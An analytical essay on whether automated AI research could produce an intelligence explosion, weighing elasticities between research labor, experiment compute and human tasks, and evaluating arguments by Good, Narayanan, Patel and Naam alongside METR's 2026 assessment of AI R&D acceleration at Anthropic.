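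Once AI does every research task, σ_T (between automated and human-only research tasks) no longer matters. But Aschenbrenner's forecast of ten years of progress in one year still requires a high enough σ_C, the elasticity between research labor and experiment compute. If λ is 0.6, research input has to rise about 46-fold for progress to be ten times as fast on average, and by more if ideas get harder to find. From a balanced start with fixed experiment compute, 100,000 times the labor raises research input only 5.5-fold at a σ_C of 0.71, which makes progress 2.8 times as fast. At a σ_C of 1 (Cobb–Douglas), research input rises 316-fold and progress is about 32 times as fast. The forecast could therefore be far too high or quite conservative, depending on σ_C and on how much software improvements reduce the compute each experiment needs.

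Cunningham and colleagues answer Good directly, writing that an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if something else limits the feedback loop. METR, the nonprofit where two of them work, published a short version of their analysis, *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which lists the possible limits separately. It says that an acceleration could fizzle out for lack of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments, or because AI gets better only at certain kinds of algorithms or only at research, but that a substantial acceleration remains possible. This reply addresses the right question. It shows that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, but without a good estimate of σ_C it can't show that an explosion is unlikely.

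Not everyone who expects an explosion makes Good's assumption. The compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario budgeted for experiments separately. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* nevertheless says the scenario's underlying premise is that a fully automated pipeline is all an intelligence explosion takes, a view it attributes to many people. Forethought also defended the possibility of an explosion by arguing about σ_C and the cost of experiments.

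Evidence that AI can replace researchers would not answer the objection that experiments limit progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* derives its ceiling by assuming that AI already substitutes perfectly for human researchers. Better coding agents or a higher share of automated tasks would bring a laboratory to that point sooner, but would not change what happens afterward.

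### Whether research can do without human judgment

In September 2026, an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's research Claude leads prompted speculation about an intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks to AI, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different things. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize, so they would remain a bottleneck.

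This claim is about σ_T and the share of research that stays human, so it addresses the right question, but it leaves the tightness of the bottleneck unspecified. Benjamin Jones names three things that determine AI's effect on a field of research: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose the work between tasks is 20 percent of research. Unlimited AI labor could then raise research capacity fivefold if σ_T is 0 and 25-fold if σ_T is 0.5. With λ at 0.5, progress would be about 2.2 or 5 times as fast. AI could therefore improve several times faster than it does now even if Narayanan is right that people remain essential.

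His main precedent is software engineering. Many companies now have AI write almost all their code, but they ship software only moderately faster, still need engineers, and may not have improved results for their users. This is better evidence about σ_T than factory data, because coding is also a large part of AI research. But a moderate speedup is consistent with both a low and a moderate σ_T. If writing code was 30 percent of engineers' work, unlimited free code would raise output at most 1.4-fold at an elasticity of 0 and about twofold at 0.5. The results for users also depend on how much people want more software, which is a question about the economy. Narayanan himself says the precedent is no guarantee.

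He also wants people to remain a bottleneck because that keeps them in control of AI development. If companies or governments required human review at certain points, the human-only share of research would stop shrinking. Better AI alone couldn't remove that limit, and we couldn't judge whether the rule was wise by measuring σ_T.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) answers a related doubt about human judgment. He quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel responds that AI has solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, without that ability. He thinks judgment matters even less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand concepts, whereas AI companies mainly want to know which training recipe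 works. In his view, the equivalent of working through random conjectures would be enormously valuable to these companies.

In terms of the task model, Patel thinks persistence can replace judgment in AI research, either because σ_T is high or because few research tasks depend on judgment. His evidence comes from mathematics, but he gives a reason to expect AI research to be similar. The weakness in the comparison is that checking a formal proof takes little compute, while researchers often have to train a model to find out whether a new recipe works.

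Suppose a researcher with good judgment picks ideas that work one time in five, and an AI system without it picks ideas that work one time in a hundred. The AI needs 20 times as many experiments for each success. If the laboratory's chips are fixed, the AI can keep up only if each experiment uses a twentieth of the compute, however many AI workers are suggesting ideas. AI systems may therefore remove the need for human judgment by persisting through more experiments, in which case Patel's answer about σ_T depends on σ_C.

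| Claim | Elasticity required | Elasticity invoked or assumed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosin: few people noticed superintelligence, so there was no explosion | σ_C, and σ_T while automation is partial | σ_Y | Misses the question unless σ_Y is high |
| Pethokoukis: self-improving AI is the road to explosive growth | σ_Y, with broad capabilities | σ_T and σ_C | Incomplete, though he notes that bottlenecks exist |
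| Moll and Imas: capabilities can explode without double-digit growth | σ_Y | σ_Y | Meets the question |
| Good: machines that design better machines must cause an explosion | σ_C | σ_T | Incomplete; Cunningham and colleagues name the missing conditions |
| Narayanan: essential human work will remain a bottleneck | σ_T in AI research | σ_T in software companies | Meets the question with indirect evidence |
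| Patel: AI research needs little human judgment | σ_T in AI research, and σ_C for the additional experiments | Substitution between tasks in mathematics | Partly meets the question |

### Which limits Naam relies on

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a post on Smith's blog, Naam (2026) argues that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He distinguishes five types of AI self-improvement, from making human researchers more productive to a runaway loop that ends in superintelligence. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will become a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough. He doesn't forecast economic growth in that argument, so weak links in the economy don't affect it.

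Some of his evidence concerns tasks that AI can't yet do reliably. Without human help, OpenAI's models succeeded only 86 percent of the time on internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. This unreliability limits α, the share of research tasks that AI can do, but better AI could remove the limit.

That wouldn't refute Naam's main argument. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, his follow-up from October, he writes that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research and coding. Part of his reason is that ideas get harder to find, which is a claim about β and therefore about r, the returns to research. He also argues that extra AI agents help more with solving many problems quickly than with solving harder ones, and that their gains on hard problems may level off. This is close to a claim about λ, the discount for parallel work.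 Neither r nor λ is an elasticity of substitution, so evidence that AI can replace people, or that labor can replace experiments, doesn't address his argument.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a theoretical reason to worry about parallel work. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output by repeating the same process, but two research teams that make the same discovery have discovered only one thing. If the gains from extra AI workers did level off, progress would hit a ceiling much like the one from a low σ_C, but adding chips for experiments wouldn't raise it.

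Patel's prediction that AI will soon match the best researchers mostly addresses the tasks that AI can't do yet. He comes closer to Naam's main point when he argues that AI researchers could find many easy improvements by connecting ideas from neighboring fields. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, believes that people could have invented it two years earlier. If many such ideas remain, AI could speed up research a great deal at first. But they would run out, and Naam's argument is about what happens after that. Smith describes the debate as a race between AI's growing ability to find ideas and the growing difficulty of finding them. That describes the disagreement between Naam and Patel well but leaves out σ_C.

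Naam illustrates his estimate of the loop's strength with the model of Cunningham and colleagues. They multiply three output elasticities: the effect of research on algorithms over time, the effect of better AI on research, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. Using the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, they get roughly 0.6, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With their other inputs unchanged, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would correspond to a productivity gain of only 1.3- to 1.6-fold.

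The product describes the loop at one moment, and the effect of better AI on research can change quickly. That effect rises as AI takes over more tasks and falls if AI labor grows much faster than the inputs it needs. How fast it falls depends on σ_T and σ_C. Naam says his conclusion should change as the data do. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has probably been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

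## Measurements of 2025 and 2026, and which elasticity each one informs

Most of the new evidence on AI research concerns how strongly research responds to AI now. An elasticity of substitution describes how that response changes as one input becomes abundant relative to another, and current data contain little information about this. As in the factory studies, doubling labor hardly separates the candidate values of σ_C. From a balanced start with fixed experiment compute, it raises research 1.38-fold at a σ_C of 0.71, 1.41-fold under Cobb–Douglas and 1.47-fold at a σ_C of 2.58. With λ at 0.6, progress speeds up by 21, 23 or 26 percent, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell these apart. A small mistake about the starting point would also matter more than σ_C. If compute's weight were 0.4 instead of 0.5, research would rise 1.52-fold under Cobb–Douglas, more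 than in any of the three cases above.

Labs have also been buying chips while adding labor, so the ratio of labor to compute has changed less than either one. Tadepalli cites growth of about 2.3-fold a year in OpenAI's staff and 3.7-fold a year in compute spending. If AI had also made each researcher four times as productive in the same year, the ratio of labor to compute would have risen 2.5-fold. Research per unit of compute would then have risen 1.5-fold, 1.6-fold or 1.7-fold at the same three values of σ_C. The three values give very different answers only when labor outgrows compute a hundredfold or more, which hasn't happened yet.

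### Measuring the loop at one point

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by not estimating a production function for research. They think its form isn't obvious, because it depends on how much greater intelligence helps research. The present strength of the loop depends only on how research responds to a small change in AI. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, which Naam also uses, is that three output elasticities multiply to more than 1: the returns to research (r), the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of AI capability to algorithms.

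The calculation uses an r of about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale. Multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) has added roughly 6.5 points to the index, and the calculation assumes that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The condition therefore holds if one more point raises research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

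Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain. If that figure is right, and all of the gain came from those 16 points, the actual response was about 9 percent more productivity per point. On these numbers, a year's algorithmic progress (a tripling) adds 7 points and raises research effort 1.9-fold, but research effort would have to triple for the next tripling to arrive as quickly.

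The conclusion depends on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which the efficiency of the whole software stack grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of them was worth 17 percent.

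A METR (2026) survey of technical workers points the other way. Respondents reported separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the self-reported gains as 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how to calculate the response from spending. Under cost minimization, it equals the share of the research budget that goes to running AI workers, multiplied by a number that compares smarter workers with more workers, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach 15 percent, a laboratory would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI workers at the high end of that range, and all of it at the low end. If the share is a tenth, each point is worth only 1.5 to 3 percent. The gap between this and the staff's figure suggests that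 either the staff overestimate their gains or laboratories would profit from running many more AI workers. We can't tell which, because laboratories don't publish the share.

A single measurement of the response can't separate σ_T, σ_C and the share of tasks AI can do, because all three affect it. Repeated measurements would be more informative. If labor doubles relative to compute from a balanced start, labor's output elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.43 at a σ_C of 0.71, stays at 0.5 under Cobb–Douglas and rises to 0.60 at a σ_C of 2.58. These elasticities are easier to tell apart than the factors by which output grows, which are 1.38, 1.41 and 1.47. The measurements would have to cover research labor as a whole, though, because the response to AI alone also changes whenever AI learns to do a new task.

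Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for the training compute of models released since 2024, the split of research spending between people, experiments and AI workers, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They would also like a randomized trial of how much a more capable AI raises productivity. The most informative of these about substitution would be the spending split over several years, by the same logic as income shares in the economy. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding agents could reflect gross substitution, but it could also reflect agents becoming able to do more.

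### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, including results for unreleased models.

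METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speedup was 1.9-fold, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible. The index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

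METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls that figure very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

This is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research noticeably. It does not test the loop condition, because Anthropic's staff and chips were growing at the same time, and the condition is about what would happen if they stopped growing.

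Algorithmic progress probably sped up by more than 1.9-fold. Scores also rise because of more training compute, and in a breakdown that Tadepalli cites, algorithms account for 52 percent of past growth. If compute's contribution stayed the same, algorithms had to improve 2.7 times as fast as before to produce a 1.9-fold speedup in scores. AI's 80 percent share of the acceleration would by itself make algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast.

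The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. From a balanced start with fixed experiment compute, 12 times the labor would raise research input 2.6-fold if σ_C is 0.71, 3.5-fold under Cobb–Douglas (σ_C = 1) and 5.3-fold if σ_C is 2.58. The σ_C implied by a 2.4-fold speedup depends on λ. If λ is 1, research input rose 2.4-fold, which suggests a σ_C slightly below 0.71. If λ is 0.6, it rose 4.2-fold, which suggests a σ_C above 1. The same report can therefore support either side of the argument about bottlenecks. METR also treats the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered them quickly and one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. If the true gain in labor was fourfold, even perfect substitution for compute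 would raise research input only 2.5-fold, so no σ_C could produce the 4.2-fold rise that a λ of 0.6 requires.

METR's findings don't give σ_T either. Estimating it would require knowing which tasks AI does, how much AI labor goes into them and how people's work on the remaining tasks limits total output.

METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment, and it says it is not confident in the finding. Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,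 defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster. An estimate of σ_C would need that information about what drives the speedup.

Even the unredacted evidence might not determine σ_C. A low σ_C limits research when labor far outgrows experiment compute, and Anthropic has kept adding compute. In a year when compute kept growing, we would expect to see no bottleneck whether σ_C is 0.71 or 2.58.

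### Eight times as much code

Another estimate of AI's effect on research starts from code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply from this increase that coding agents more than doubled researchers' total output. Kwa's colleagues at METR partly disagree.

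A simple model shows that this isn't evidence about σ_T, even though coding and the rest of research are different tasks. In the model, a researcher used to spend half of her time coding and half on everything else, AI speeds up only the coding, and she divides her time to get the most research done. The table shows what must have happened for her to produce eight times as much code.

| Elasticity between coding and other research work | Coding became faster by a factor of | Share of her time now spent coding | Rise in her research output |
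|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9-fold |

Her output rises by nearly the same amount in every row, so eight times as much code is compatible with any of these elasticities. The share of her time she spent coding at the start matters more. If it was 30 percent instead of half, her output rises 1.8-fold to 1.9-fold. Kwa's conclusion might therefore hold for almost any value of σ_T, but not if coding is a small part of research.

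The middle columns differ a great deal, however. A laboratory that knew how much faster coding had become, or how its researchers' time had shifted, could estimate the elasticity directly. If researchers now spend much less time on code than they did in 2024, coding and the rest of their work are gross complements. Time diaries would be easier to collect than most of the data that economists want from laboratories, and they would disclose little about a laboratory's algorithms. They would need careful interpretation, though, because AI also helps with the other work. If AI sped up both kinds of work by the same factor, researchers would divide their time as before at any elasticity, and an analyst who ignored the speedup in the other work would wrongly infer an elasticity of 1.

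### Why σ_T explains only 2 percent

Tadepalli instead uses growth rates over several years. He calculates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of AI's efficiency at running fixed tasks (0.92 a year) by the growth rate of research labor at leading laboratories (0.86 a year). These are continuous rates, equivalent to increases of about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

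The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. The highest comes from falling prices for running open models, which is closest to what he wants to measure, and by itself would make the returns 1.36. The lowest counts only training improvements that help equally at every scale, and by itself would make the returns 0.1.

To estimate the capability returns, he needs to know how fast the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. There is no public list of those tasks, so he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a 50 percent success rate. From the human completion times for 96 of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He then adjusts for the part of horizon growth that came from more compute and,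 using a σ_T of 0.61, gets capability returns of 3.45. This assumes that AI research has about the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's suite, and that a task's length is what makes it hard for AI.

He then ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible inputs. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of them and the capability condition in 85 percent. Both held in 49 percent, and those simulations led to an explosion. He chose the input ranges to span the published evidence, and he warns that the 49 percent is a share of the combinations he tried, not the probability of an explosion.

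Learning σ_T exactly would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion, because σ_T affects only the capability condition, which holds in most simulations anyway. Efficiency growth affects the condition that is close to failing.

None of this applies to σ_C, because the model leaves out experiment compute. σ_C therefore has no share of the model's uncertainty, however important it is in reality. Suppose we add experiment compute, with an even chance that σ_C is above or below 1, and assume that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. If σ_C is above 1, 49 percent of the simulations still produce an explosion, and if it is below 1, none do. Learning which is true would remove about a third of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than any input in the original simulations except efficiency growth. If σ_C is exactly 1 and compute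 has half the weight, an explosion requires the smaller of the two returns to exceed 2. The upper end of Tadepalli's 95 percent interval for that return is 2.21, so only a few percent of the simulations would produce an explosion.

### Cutting the returns by a factor of three

Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates of r. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for language models and computer vision in 2025. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden also estimated it for computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues did so for chess programs. The last column shows what remains of each central estimate if two-thirds of research spending goes to compute and σ_C is 1.

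| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | After allowing for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.63 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.42 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.40 |
| Efficiency of running AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.36 |
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.28 |

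Ho and Whitfill make this adjustment, estimating labor's weight from the one-third of spending that goes to people. The returns that matter for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips are therefore a third of r. This puts all of their central estimates below 1. The upper ends of the ranges are also below 1, except for language models and Davidson and Houlden's estimate for computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill get the factor of three by measuring a spending share, which gives an output elasticity, and assuming that σ_C is 1, so the factor is not a measurement of σ_C. The adjustment would be unnecessary in the long run if σ_C were above 1, and far too small if it were below 1. They also assume that better software doesn't make experiments cheaper. If experiments got cheaper half as fast as AI workers did (κ = 0.5), the adjustment would lower the returns by only a third, and the language-model estimate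 would be 1.26 instead of 0.63.

The estimates of r are rough. For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted published papers as the research input. This count misses ideas from other fields, such as the shortcut connections between layers, which came to language models from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed the rate was constant. When they used OpenAI's staff and compute spending as the input instead, they estimated r at about 0.95 before any adjustment for fixed chips. These estimates of r depend on σ_C but don't help to estimate σ_C.

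### Experiments with compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill concluded that more analysis of the same historical data would add little, and proposed experiments instead. One is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they achieve. This would be the most direct test of σ_C, because the budgets wouldn't depend on a team's talent or its investors' optimism, which probably influenced the budgets of the four companies in Whitfill and Wu's regression.

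How much research slows depends heavily on how much compute a team loses. The table shows how many times slower research would become if the team kept its people but lost chips, assuming labor and compute are balanced at the start.

| Experiment compute | σ_C = 0.71 | σ_C = 1 | σ_C = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| A hundredth | 26 | 10 | 2.8 |

A single cut in compute can't identify the elasticity, because a different compute weight can produce the same slowdown, as with the informal guess about a tenfold cut. With two successive tenfold cuts, the second causes a larger proportional slowdown than the first if the inputs are gross complements, an equal one under Cobb–Douglas, and a smaller one if they are gross substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues' survey of research managers covers only a doubling, where the predicted differences are tiny and the answers would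 be guesses.

Such an experiment also has problems. A team with few chips can copy what better-equipped teams discover, which would make chips look less necessary than they are. Teams with a few months to adjust would find fewer ways around a shortage than a whole field could in five years, which would bias the result the other way. The result also depends on whether improvements that work only on small models count as success, since a team with a hundredth of the chips may find many of these.

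Ho and Whitfill's second proposal addresses that last problem by testing how well algorithms found in small runs work in large ones. The results would help show how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests (the x in Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier regression), and so which kind of experiment belongs in the formula for σ_C. Only companies with enough chips for a very large training run could do this test at the relevant scale. A third proposal, to find out how much software progress comes from better training data, concerns r and whether the loop might run short of something other than chips, but it wouldn't measure an elasticity of substitution.

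AI agents could replace the teams of people, and METR already has part of the setup. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1 percent speedup. Agents found their first improvements for much less, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, which is evidence of diminishing returns to agents on one task. Because the costs combine the agents' own computation with the chips for their experiments, we can't tell from the result which of the two limited progress.

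Giving agents separate budgets for thinking and experiments could measure σ_C on the NanoGPT task in a few weeks. One group would get ten times the thinking, another ten times the experiments, and a third both. NanoGPT is so small that each experiment takes little compute, and agents can try almost everything. A high σ_C there would be weak evidence about research on the largest models, where one experiment can occupy thousands of chips for days.
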